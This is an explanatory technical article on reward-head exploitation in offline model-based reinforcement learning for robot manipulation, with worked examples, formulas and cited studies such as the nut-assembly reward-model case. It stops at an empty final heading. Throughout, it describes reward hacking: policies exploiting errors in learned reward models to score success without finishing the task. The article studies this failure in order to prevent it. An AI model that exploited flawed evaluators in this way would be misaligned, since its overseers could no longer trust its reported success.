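# Reward-head exploitation in robotic manipulation with offline model-based reinforcement learning

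## How a robot policy is trained inside a learned model, and what the reward head does there

In offline model-based reinforcement learning, engineers fit a predictive model to a fixed set of recorded robot attempts, then train the robot's control program inside that model without running the robot. The model contains no real outcomes, so training relies on a small neural network, the reward head, to determine whether the task is complete. This can lead to reward-head exploitation, in which training comes to favor motions that the reward head scores as successful even though they leave the task undone.

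The approach is attractive for manipulation, the handling of objects with arms and grippers, because trial and error on a real arm uses a lot of resources. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), lists time, equipment, energy and human supervision among them, and adds that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue.

### One task and its vocabulary

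Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a cup from a table and set it on a tray. A camera films the scene, and several times a second a program called the policy turns the latest image into a motor command. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward, a number attached to each moment of the task. The simplest reward is 1 when the cup stands on the tray and 0 otherwise. Engineers call this a sparse success signal because almost every moment of an attempt yields 0. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), a paper on learning rewards for real robots, assumes the same binary signal and notes that it offers little guidance for exploration. An arm that just misses the handle receives the same 0 as an arm that never moves.

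In a conventional simulator, software can read the position of the cup and assign the reward directly. On a real table, a person has to judge success or a sensor has to detect it, and indirect signs can mislead. Gao and colleagues give the example of grasping a mug, where a closed gripper does not by itself confirm a secure grasp.

The offline data are recordings of past attempts at the task. Each recording contains camera images and the commands sent to the arm, and some include a label for whether the attempt succeeded. People operating the arm remotely or an earlier policy may have produced these attempts. The dataset stays fixed once training begins.

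A camera image contains far more numbers than the task requires, so most systems compress it into a shorter vector called the latent state. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), traces this development. Early "visual foresight" systems predicted future pixels, PlaNet later predicted compact latent states, and the Dreamer family went on to train policies on sequences of such states. The survey concludes that a predictive model need not generate realistic images if its internal state preserves the information that decisions require. For the cup, that information includes whether it is upright and whether it is on the tray or leaning against the rim, details that may occupy only a few pixels.

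### The training loop

Training starts with an encoder, a network that converts each recorded image into a latent state. A second network, the dynamics network, takes a latent state and a motor command and learns to predict the latent state of the next recorded image. Together, the two networks form the world model.

Next, someone marks the recorded frames in which the cup stands on the tray, and the reward head learns to output a high probability of success for the latent states of those frames and a low one for the rest.

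From this point, the recordings serve only as starting points. The training program picks a recorded moment, for example one with the gripper just above the cup, and passes its latent state to the policy. The policy outputs a command, the dynamics network predicts the next latent state, and the two steps repeat to produce an imagined rollout. The reward head scores every state in the rollout. The training program then makes commands more probable if they led to higher scores than expected, and less probable otherwise. This cycle can repeat many thousands of times using only computation. Engineers return to the real table only when they put the finished policy on the arm.

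Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues (2025) built this loop for a robot arm in *DiWA* and used the predicted probability itself as the reward. Other designs convert the probability first, partly because a cup that stays on the tray for thirty imagined steps would otherwise earn thirty rewards. *Dream to Remember* (2026) rounds the probability to 0 or 1 and ends the rollout once the unrounded value passes 0.90. *DexWAC* (2026), a model for robot hands, scales the training rewards so that they total 1 in each successful episode and 0 in each failed one.

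Some systems use the same components to plan. *MODIP* (El Asri, Gratias-Quiquandon et al., 2026) samples many candidate command sequences, rolls each one out in the latent space and shifts the sampling toward those with the highest predicted reward. The robot executes the start of the best plan, then searches again from the new observation. *MODIP* continues to learn from new interaction after its offline phase, so it is only partly an offline method. Its search still ranks motions by predicted reward, as policy training does, so it can select a motion whose reward the reward model overestimates.

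### Reward beyond the end of the rollout

Imagined rollouts are short because small prediction errors accumulate from step to step. If a rollout ends while the gripper is still carrying the cup toward the tray, every predicted reward in it may be 0 even though the motion is good. The value head, another small network on the latent state, addresses this problem by estimating the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less.

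Dreamer-style systems combine the two outputs in a quantity known as the λ-return. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, uses in its code, the return at step $t$ is

$$R_t = \hat r_t + \gamma c_t\left[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\right], \qquad R_T = v_T .$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the output of the reward head and $v_t$ is the output of the value head. The discount $\gamma$ is just below 1, and $c_t$ is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much weight the calculation gives to rewards further along the rollout relative to the value estimate for the next state.

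Suppose a rollout has three steps with predicted rewards 0, 0 and 1, it ends with the success, and an untrained value head still outputs 0 everywhere. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the returns from the last step to the first are 1, 0.94 and 0.88, so the earlier steps receive credit for the final reward. They receive the same credit if the reward head predicted that 1 by mistake. Because the value head trains on these returns, it gradually learns to overestimate the states that lead to the misjudged one, which inflates the returns even of rollouts that stop before reaching it.

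### Dreamer 4 as a worked example

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe Dreamer 4, a large version of this design, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They demonstrated it in the video game Minecraft but chose the offline setting with robots in mind, because running a partly trained policy on a physical machine is often unsafe.

Training has three phases. In the first, one network learns to compress video frames, and a 1.6-billion-parameter transformer learns to predict the compressed frames that follow from mouse and keyboard actions. The data are 2,541 hours of gameplay by paid contractors.

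In the second phase, Hafner and colleagues add an input that specifies one of twenty tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a pickaxe, and attach two small networks. The policy head learns to imitate the recorded actions, and the reward head learns to predict the task reward, which is sparse and binary and comes from the event annotations in the dataset. Both heads receive the world model's state, but the world model does not receive the task input, so the choice of task can affect the predicted future only through the actions. Half of the training sequences in this phase show a completed task, and Hafner and colleagues exclude these from the dynamics loss to avoid "optimistic generations", meaning predicted futures that turn out well too often.

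The heads are small compared with the model they are attached to. In a reproduction of the architecture for *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), the reward head and the imitation head together have about 20 million parameters.

The third phase trains the policy in imagination. Each rollout starts from a recorded context, and the reward head scores it. Only the policy head and a new value head change, so the reward head keeps the errors it had at the end of the second phase. The policy update uses the sign of the advantage (the λ-return minus the value estimate) and ignores its size. A slight overestimate by the reward head can therefore affect the update as much as a large one if it makes the advantage positive. A penalty for departing from a frozen copy of the imitation policy counteracts this by keeping the new policy near behavior in the recordings.

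Hafner and colleagues tested the policy in the real game over 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. It made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes before imagination training and in 29.0% after it. The share of episodes with a diamond rose from zero to 0.7%, which they present as the first diamonds from offline data alone. Because these figures count events in the game rather than predicted rewards, they are good evidence that the reward head was accurate enough to be useful on these tasks. Hafner and colleagues also state on the project page that the reward model accurately identifies success in imagined scenarios, but they illustrate this with sample videos and give no error rate.

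How far the result carries over to a robot arm is less clear. Minecraft records exactly when a player obtains an item, so labels for the reward head are easy to obtain and nearly free of error. No comparable record exists of when a robot places a cup on a tray. Hafner and colleagues also trained the world model on 180 hours of robot video, and people could then steer the imagined arm to pick up objects or flip over a bowl. That demonstration did not include a reward head or a trained robot policy.

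### What the reward head learns from its labels

For a task that either succeeds or fails, the usual training objective for the reward head is binary cross-entropy. With $N$ labeled states, where $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of success, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right].$$

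Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given state. A true success with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, while a failure with the same score adds about 2.30. Training therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but only on labeled states.

Success frames are usually rare. If the cup stands on the tray in 5 frames out of 200, a head that outputs a low probability everywhere has a low average loss. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) weights the success and failure terms of the loss by $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, and sets $\eta$ to 0.5 so that both groups count equally.

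Systems also differ in what they feed to the classifier. El Asri and colleagues train theirs on actions and on latent states that the dynamics network has predicted several steps ahead, so the training inputs resemble those the classifier receives during planning. *WoVR* (2026) uses predicted camera images instead of latent states and trains a success classifier with the same loss. In each case the labels come from recorded experience, so the loss sets no target for states unlike any in the recordings, and training the policy can lead to such states.

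### Precision, recall and AUROC

Researchers check a reward head by comparing its scores with outcomes known from another source, such as a simulator's state or a human observer. The invented counts below describe 100 attempts at the cup task.

| Predicted probability of success | Cup on the tray | Cup not on the tray |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 24 | 6 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 12 | 12 |
| Below 0.5 | 4 | 42 |
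| All attempts | 40 | 60 |

If every score of 0.5 or more counts as a success, the reward head predicts 54 successes, of which 36 are real. The other 18 are false positives, failed attempts that scored at least 0.5. Precision, the share of predicted successes that are real, is 36 out of 54, or 0.67. Recall, the share of real successes that the head detects, is 36 out of 40, or 0.90. Raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves 6 false positives and increases precision to 0.80, but reduces recall to 0.60.

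AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as one half. The table contains 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. If attempts in the same row are treated as ties, the successes' wins plus half the ties total 2,028, which gives an AUROC of 0.845. A head that scored at random would get 0.5.

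*VLAW* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether a robot's attempt succeeded. The model recognized 15 of 22 true successes, a recall of 0.68. Its direct yes-or-no answers also counted many failures as successes, so the researchers accepted an attempt only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives.

False positives matter more here than missed successes, which only withhold reward from good motions. A false positive rewards a bad motion, and training then produces more of it. Precision also depends on the ratio of successes to failures. If the table contained ten times as many failures, with the same spread of scores, precision at the 0.8 threshold would drop from 0.80 to 0.29, while recall and AUROC would not change. Good metrics on recorded data are therefore limited evidence of how well the reward head will judge the motions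 a policy produces later in training.

### Names for the failure

"Reward-head exploitation" is a descriptive name, not an established term. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) use "reward delusions" for cases where an agent exploits errors in a learned reward model to get high reward without doing the intended task. "Reward hacking" is the broader and more common term, and "hallucinated success" is another variant. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning often use the term "model exploitation", which Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) associate with regions with little data in *RENEW*.

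*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally separates two of these terms. Two reward functions are "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order in the same environment. Two models of the dynamics are "exploitable" if they produce such a reversal under the same reward. Suppose one policy sets the cup on the tray in eight attempts out of ten and receives an average predicted reward of 0.7, while another succeeds in two out of ten but receives 0.9 because it leaves the cup leaning on the rim. If the dynamics are correct, this is reward hacking in the formal sense, and "reward-head exploitation" refers to this case. Many authors use "model exploitation" more loosely, for any gain a policy draws from an error in the learned model, whether in the dynamics or in the reward.

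A well-known early example was a dynamics error. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned copy of a video game and found that it moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all during some rollouts. With the cup, the model would make a similar error if it predicted that the cup rises with the gripper when the fingers would really have slipped. The reward head might score that predicted state correctly. In a reward error, the model correctly predicts the leaning cup, but the reward head scores it as a success. Engineers can distinguish the two by running the same commands on the real arm and encoding the resulting images. If the reward head still gives the failed attempt a high score, at least part of the error lies in the reward head.

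## Why training on a fixed dataset leaves the reward head's errors open to exploitation

A policy trained in imagined rollouts can collect far more reward in them than on the real arm. The difference between the imagined and real returns is exactly the sum of two parts, one due to errors in the reward head and the other to errors in the dynamics network. Training pushes both parts upward because it maximizes the imagined return, which equals the real return plus these two parts.

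### Two terms in the gap

Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the reward head's prediction. Write $\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}$ for the average over a policy's imagined rollouts and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}$ for the average over real attempts by the same policy. A faultless judge who scored the imagined rollouts would give them a return of $\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$. Adding and subtracting that quantity gives

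$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \hat r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t(\hat r_t-r_t)\Big]}_{\text{reward term}}+\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}-\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big)\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]}_{\text{dynamics term}} .$$

When the reward head scores a leaning cup as a success, the error adds to the reward term. When the dynamics model predicts a lift but the real cup would have slipped, the error adds to the dynamics term, because the task then succeeds more often in the model than in reality.

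The training program computes only the imagined return, which equals the real return plus these two terms. Each update increases this sum, no matter which of the three parts grows. The direction of the update depends on how much predicted reward a small change in the commands can gain. Setting the cup upright on the tray may require an accurate approach, a level gripper and a well-timed release, and the true reward stays at 0 until all of these are nearly right. Leaning the cup against the rim may be possible from many angles. If the reward head scores that outcome highly, small changes to the policy raise the reward term long before they raise the real success rate.

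Roboticists knew of the problem before the current generation of world models. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) reviewed robots that planned with learned video prediction and reported that the planner could exploit inaccuracies in both the model and the reward function, which made performance inconsistent.

### Random noise and systematic bias

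Not every reward error is harmful. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, worked out the effect of two kinds of error on REINFORCE, a basic training method that samples $K$ rollouts and makes actions more probable in proportion to the discounted reward that followed them. They first assumed that each reward carries independent random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The method's estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to change the policy, is then still correct on average. The noise adds at most

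$$\frac{\sigma^2 H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

to the variance of the estimate, where $H$ is the length of a rollout and $W$ measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to the policy's parameters. Doubling the number of rollouts halves this bound.

A systematic error, by contrast, does not average out over rollouts. Suppose the reward is wrong by the same amount $b(s,a)$ whenever state $s$ and action $a$ recur, and let $B(\theta)$ be the expected discounted sum of these errors for a policy with parameters $\theta$. The average gradient is then the correct one plus $\nabla_\theta B(\theta)$. This extra term does not depend on the number of rollouts $K$, so increasing $K$ makes the gradient estimate more precise without correcting its direction.

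A frozen reward head's errors are systematic because it gives the same latent state the same score every time. Each error persists throughout training, even though the errors may look random across a test set, with some scores too high and others too low. In the formula, if the head overrated every state by 0.1, $B$ would be the same for all policies over a fixed number of steps, so its gradient would be zero and the error would be harmless. Systematic errors do damage when they favor one motion over another.

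### A test that separates the two errors

To find out whether the reward head or the dynamics network caused a particular failure, engineers can take an imagined rollout that the reward head scored as a success and send its commands to the real arm. If the real attempt fails, for example with the cup left leaning on the rim, they encode the real camera images and run the reward head on the resulting latent states. If it still scores the attempt as a success, the error is in the reward head. If it now scores the attempt as a failure, the real states differ from the imagined ones, which points to the dynamics network.

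An apparent reward-head error may instead come from the encoder. If the encoder maps a leaning cup and a standing cup to almost the same latent state, no reward head that uses this state could distinguish them. Training a new classifier on correctly labeled latent states from both outcomes would help to check this, because it can succeed only if those states contain the difference. Contact between objects is also sensitive to small variations, so a single execution may fail by chance. Repeating the commands several times from the same starting position reduces the risk of drawing a conclusion from a chance failure.

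Averaged over many executions, the test measures $\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\sum_t\gamma^t(\hat r_t-r_t)]$, the reward head's overestimate on real states. The reward term in the equation above is its overestimate on imagined states. The two agree when the dynamics are accurate. When the dynamics are inaccurate, the dynamics network may produce latent states that never arise from real images, and the reward head may overrate them. A reward head that passes the test can therefore still contribute to the gap.

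### How a precise reward head becomes an imprecise one

An invented example shows how much the reward term can grow while the reward head stays the same. In 1,000 rollouts of the cup task, 100 succeed. The head correctly labels 98 of these as successes, but it also labels 9 of the 900 failures as successes. All 9 come from the motion that leaves the cup leaning on the rim, which occurs only 10 times. The counts on the right are from another 1,000 rollouts, after training has changed the policy.

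| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 100 | 100 |
| Real successes scored as success | 98 | 98 |
| Rollouts with the leaning cup | 10 | 600 |
| Leaning cups scored as success | 9 | 540 |
| Other failures, none scored as success | 890 | 300 |
| Predicted success rate | 11% | 64% |
| True success rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 92% | 15% |

The reward head scores nine out of ten leaning cups as successes both before and after training, and its recall stays at 98%. Training changes only the mix of motions, making the motion that the head wrongly scores as a success common instead of rare. Precision, which was high at first, therefore drops to 15%. AUROC also falls, from about 0.99 to 0.69, because the failures become harder to recognize.

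A real success still earns slightly more than a leaning cup, with a detection rate of 98% against 90%. A policy that always set the cup down properly would therefore have a higher imagined return than the exploit, but training settles on the exploit in this example because it is easier to reach. A penalty for departing from the original policy slows the shift toward the exploit but does not reverse it, because the ideal policy under a standard penalty of this kind still reweights each outcome exponentially by its predicted reward.

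### What a fixed dataset leaves out

Recorded robot data is likely to leave gaps in the reward head's training. Much of the data comes from people operating the arm and trying to succeed, so it contains few failures, and those few are the mistakes of a skilled operator. A partly trained policy makes different mistakes, which the reward head has to score without having been trained on labeled examples of them.

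Even when the dataset contains the motion, misjudging it barely raises the training loss. If the head gave each of the 9 misjudged rollouts a score of 0.9 and each counted as one example, together they would add about 0.02 to the average cross-entropy over 1,000 examples. The error would also have little effect on results from a test set drawn from the same recordings, because the motion appears in about one in a hundred attempts.

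The most important check missing from the offline setting is a real trial of the new policy. Before training, an engineer watching random attempts would need about 69 of them for an even chance of seeing one leaning cup. After training, the motion makes up 60% of attempts, so five trials would miss it only 1% of the time. Optimization has made the error easy to see, but only if someone runs the arm. The reward head that made the mistake also scores every imagined rollout, so generating more of them doesn't reveal it.

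Online training includes those trials. The policy acts in the real environment, the leaning cup earns a reward of 0, and the program adds this example to the reward head's training data. Because the policy favors motions that the reward head overrates, those motions are tested most often. On a physical robot, someone or something must also label the new attempts.

### Online and offline training in 31 environments

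Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this correction matters in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. They tested DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4, on 31 simulated tasks, including locomotion, robot-arm manipulation and simple video games. An "active" agent collected its own data over a million steps. A "passive" agent trained from the start on the active agent's complete dataset and collected no data of its own. A "tandem" agent received the same batches of data as the active agent in the same order and differed only in the random initial values of its networks.

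The offline agents generally performed worse. In a small maze that the researchers examined closely, only the active agent reached the goal. The cells on its final route had a median of 650 visits in the data. The median was 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent, which had both wandered into parts of the maze that the data barely covered. In the four tasks that the researchers analyzed for value errors, the offline agents also predicted high returns for attempts that earned little, and they consistently overestimated returns by more than the active agent did.

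In one variation, Chen and colleagues gave a tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model, which in DreamerV3 includes the reward head, at every step of training. The tandem agent's performance still dropped, slightly in a hopping task and considerably in a four-legged running task. The same reward head and dynamics network were good enough for one policy but not for another that had started from different random values. Similarly, the unchanged reward head in the cup example becomes unreliable because the policy has changed.

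The type of data also mattered. Passive agents trained only on the second half of the active agent's data, a stand-in for expert demonstrations, did worse than those trained on all of it. Data from an agent that deliberately visited unfamiliar states helped in most tasks. But on two hard tasks, including a pick-and-place task, purely exploratory data led to much lower scores than task-directed data, apparently because so little of the exploratory data concerned the task.

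Passive agents regained most of their lost performance when they collected a small amount of their own data. Adding 10% self-collected data at regular intervals was enough for them to match the active agents. A second scheme collected new data only when the world model's error on the agent's latest attempts exceeded 1.35 times its error on the stored data. It achieved similar performance with an average of 5.67% self-collected data across the 31 tasks.

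The study is strong evidence that offline training leaves some kind of error uncorrected, but it does not isolate the reward head. Its error measure combines the predictions of images, dynamics, reward and episode endings, and its agents learned from simulator rewards instead of success labels. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the average predicted reward with the reward collected during evaluation, which would come closer to measuring the reward head's errors, but they leave this to future work.

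### How far mathematical guarantees reach

Better data and larger networks reduce errors, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that even small errors can leave a model exploitable under the strict definition, which requires only one pair of policies to be ranked in opposite order. Suppose the set of available policies contains an open subset, meaning at least one policy together with all sufficiently small adjustments of its action probabilities. Then any two reward functions that do not rank all policies identically are hackable, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. The same holds for two models of the dynamics. Skalse and colleagues had already proved the result for reward functions, and the paper's proof covers both cases at once.

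The proof compares the gradients of the two returns. If they point in the same direction at every policy, the two returns rank all policies alike. If their directions differ at any policy, some small change to that policy improves one return and worsens the other, and the policies before and after the change form the reversed pair. Considering only good policies does not rule out such a pair, because the theorem also holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies and for the set of all nearly deterministic ones.

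For almost any finite set of policies, there is an imperfect reward function that never reverses a ranking, but the paper gives a counterexample to the equivalent claim for dynamics. In principle, then, choosing among a short list of finished policies can be safe with an imperfect reward head, though the head an engineer has trained is not guaranteed to be one of the safe ones.

Because tiny reversals hardly matter in practice, the paper also defines a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and asks when two models never disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, measured as total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common. With rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee holds as long as

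$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, and the right side is the safe horizon. If each success earns a single reward of 1, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ corresponds to about ten percentage points of success rate. A model with $\delta = 0.01$ then has a safe horizon of 3.7 steps. At the common setting $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and $\delta$ would have to be about 0.00001 for the safe horizon to match it.

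These numbers describe the worst case, and a typical task may be much easier. The theorem on reversals proves only that a reversed pair exists, not that training would find it or that the loss would be large. All of the results assume finitely many states and actions, whereas a latent state is a vector of continuous numbers. The safe horizon also assumes that the reward is correct, so it does not protect against a reward head's errors.

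Timor and colleagues include both sources of error in one bound. If the predicted reward is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and the predicted next state never by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$, the imagined and real returns of a policy differ by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\, m\, L_r\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\, m\, L_f)} .$$

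The Lipschitz constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how much the next state, the reward and the policy's command can change relative to a change in their inputs, and $m = 1+L_\pi$. The bound held in all 525 numerical tests, but the median ratio of the bound to the actual gap was about 65.

For manipulation, the bound's assumptions are a bigger problem than its looseness. A reward that jumps from 0 to 1 when the cup stands on the tray has no finite Lipschitz constant. The bound also requires $\gamma\, m\, L_f<1$. For an arm whose next position is its current position plus the command, $L_f$ is 1, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the policy's commands could hardly depend on the camera image. Even where the bound applies, it is loose because $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is the error at the worst state. If the reward head gives one leaning cup a score of 0.9, $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is at least 0.9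 and the first term is at least 90, although no attempt can earn more than 1.

A low average reward error on held-out data is weak evidence of the reward head's accuracy on motions that those data almost never contain. In an artificial control problem, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much data cut the average reward error to about a ninth of its earlier value, while the dynamics error fell only to about 78%. Predicting one number is easier than predicting a whole state, so the reward head looks less worrying than the dynamics model when judged by average error.

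### Overestimated values with perfect dynamics

Imagined return can also go wrong when both the dynamics and the rewards are correct. For a rollout of $k$ steps, the value estimate at the end contributes a third term to the gap,

$$\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[v(s_k)-\hat V(s_k)\big],$$

where $v$ is the value estimate and $\hat V$ is the return that the policy would have collected in the model if the rollout had continued.

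Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) show how large this term can become in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced a learned model with the exact simulator, expecting established offline methods to improve, but most results got much worse. On a scale where 100 is expert level, a leading method's score fell from 112.6 to 6.1 on one hopping dataset and from 87.7 to 7.2 on one walking dataset. Only the results for a running robot called HalfCheetah held up reasonably well. The findings apply to a whole group of methods that penalize model uncertainty, because these penalties vanish when the model is exact and the methods become identical.

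The problem comes from states that a rollout can reach only on its last step, whatever the policy. Suppose rollouts last five steps and always start from recorded moments. A cup position five steps from the nearest recorded moment then appears only at the end of a rollout. The program uses that position's value to update the value of the state before it, but never updates the position's own value, because that would require a further step. Sims and colleagues call this "bootstrapping from the void". The initial values of such states are arbitrary, and some are too high. Training steers the policy toward those states, and the excess spreads backward through the other value estimates without being corrected.

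In their experiments, the estimated values grew beyond $10^{10}$. Wrong rewards could have caused this only if they had been around $10^8$ per step, but the model's rewards stayed below 10 and closely matched the true ones. In a simple two-dimensional test problem, the policy learned the task when the researchers corrected the values of only the unreachable states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

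Their practical fix, RAVL, trains an ensemble of value networks and uses the lowest estimate. The estimates tend to differ for states whose values were never updated, so the minimum is low there. With the exact simulator, RAVL scored 107.2 and 101.2 on the two datasets above. It also improved several results for a Dreamer-style agent that works from images in a latent space, although the benchmarks involve walking and running robots, not manipulation. The finding means that a high estimated return for a suspicious policy is not by itself evidence against the reward head, so the predicted rewards along the rollout need a separate check.

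### When the reward head misses real successes

Reward heads can also underestimate rewards. In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2024) compared DreamerV3's predicted rewards with the true ones in several tasks with rare rewards and found that the head missed many of the true rewards. In a simulated desk task, a robot arm had to push a block into a bin, knock another off the table and press a button. The head did not reliably predict the reward for completing the second step, and the policy stayed stuck after the first.

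Lee and colleagues trace missed rewards to the squared-error loss typical for reward models. Suppose the true reward is 1 at one time step and 0 at all others. Predicting the reward one step early produces an error at both steps, for a total loss of 2, while predicting 0 throughout gives a loss of 1. When the exact moment is hard to see, as when a block first touches a bin, omitting the reward therefore gives a lower loss than mistiming it. Spreading each reward over neighboring time steps before training the head improved both the predictions and the policies in the desk, robot-hand and earthmoving tasks. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, two of the three ways of spreading the reward gave worse policies even though the predictions had improved. Lee and colleagues suspect that the head had started to predict rewards where there were none, so a remedy for missed successes may create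 false positives.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, found another cause of the same kind of error. They studied MBPO, a method that mixes real data with short model predictions, on a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up. One network predicted both the next state and the reward, and because the two differed in numerical scale, the reward had little influence on the loss. Predicted rewards clustered near zero, which lowered the value estimates, and the policy never improved on random behavior. Rescaling the outputs brought the reward error close to zero and allowed the policy to learn.

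Reward heads therefore do not always overestimate. However, both studies trained their agents online, where new trials tend to correct overestimates but leave underestimates in place, because a policy rarely returns to states with low predicted reward. The studies provide little evidence about which error is more common in offline training. The two errors also affect training curves differently. Missed successes keep the predicted reward low, so training visibly stalls, while false positives make the predicted reward rise as it would if the robot were learning the task.

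## Predicted reward that rises while the task stays unsolved: nut assembly and a maze

In two experiments from 2026, predicted reward kept rising while the robot kept failing. The nut-assembly experiment ran in an ordinary simulator with a reward model that takes camera images as input. The maze experiment used a learned world model but collected new data throughout. Neither experiment trained an arm offline in a learned world model.

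### A reward for picking up the nut

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated arm the Assemble-Nut task from the MetaWorld benchmark, in which the arm must pick up a nut and place it onto a peg. They withheld the simulator's reward from the policy. After every time step, a vision-language model (Qwen3-VL-8B) received frames from the attempt so far and output 1 if the task looked complete and 0 otherwise.

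The learner was Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning (IBRL), which first trains one policy to imitate expert demonstrations and then trains a second by trial and error. At each step, it executes whichever policy's action has the higher estimated value. Even with the demonstrations, the arm never completed the task in any of five training runs, while the predicted reward rose to a high level. In the researchers' example sequence, the reward model outputs 1 before the nut is on the peg. They report that such premature scores often begin while the arm is picking up the nut.

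On clips from three expert demonstrations, the reward model scored 5.3% of the unfinished clips as successes but only 0.6% of the finished ones, so reward was about nine times as frequent before completion as after it. Because the model outputs only 0 or 1, its AUROC is the average of its accuracy on finished clips and its accuracy on unfinished ones, here 0.48, slightly worse than chance. An agent that can earn reward at every step can also collect it on far more than 5.3% of steps by staying in a pose that the model wrongly scores as a success.

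The arm moved in the simulator itself, so the dynamics were exact and the whole gap came from reward error. The agent collected new attempts throughout training, but they did not correct this error because the same frozen reward model scored them.

### Rewriting the instruction

The researchers' remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the vision-language model unchanged and rewrites its instruction before policy training starts. A person or the simulator labels each frame of a few demonstrations, and the program cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end one frame later each time. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates and five misjudged clips, and proposes a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it increases

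$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \cdot \text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips scored 0 and TPR is the recall on finished clips. One percentage point of false positives therefore costs as much as losing all recall. An instruction that always produces 0 gets 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and a search that finds one rarely recovers, so the program runs ten searches of 100 rounds each and takes the best result.

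The original Assemble-Nut instruction only named the task. The optimized instruction describes the nut as a gray circular object and the peg as a red cylindrical one. It requires the nut to sit fully on the peg with no visible separation, and it excludes partial placements. The table gives error rates on the demonstration clips for this task and three others.

| Task | False-positive rate, before → after | Recall, before → after |
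|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| PickPlace-Can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because the search chose the instruction using these same clips. All the demonstrations were successful, so an unfinished clip shows the early part of a good attempt. The demonstrations may not include a nut that ends up crooked against the peg, which is the equivalent of the leaning cup. Some instructions also include details that have little to do with the task. Two alternative instructions for closing a box require the gripper to lift the box off the table, which is not in the task description.

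Gumbsch and colleagues provide better evidence by training policies with the optimized instructions and scoring the policies by true success. The reward model judged each of these episodes once, at the end, so the runs do not exactly repeat the every-step experiment. Across four MetaWorld tasks, including Assemble-Nut, the optimized instructions raised success rates by up to 40% over the original ones. Policies trained on the simulator's true reward peaked at around 60–80% success, and on a mug-pushing task the optimized instruction came close to that level. In tests on two of the tasks, a vision-language model four times as large gave no substantial improvement, and asking the model to explain its answer made the policies worse.

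The method also worked on a real Franka arm that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, the policy trained with the optimized instruction had a 20% higher success rate than the one trained with the original instruction, and it matched a policy trained on a hand-written success check. That check was itself an indirect "ground truth", because it tested whether the gripper had come within a few centimeters of a target position and did not detect the lid.

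### Imagined and real reward in AntMaze

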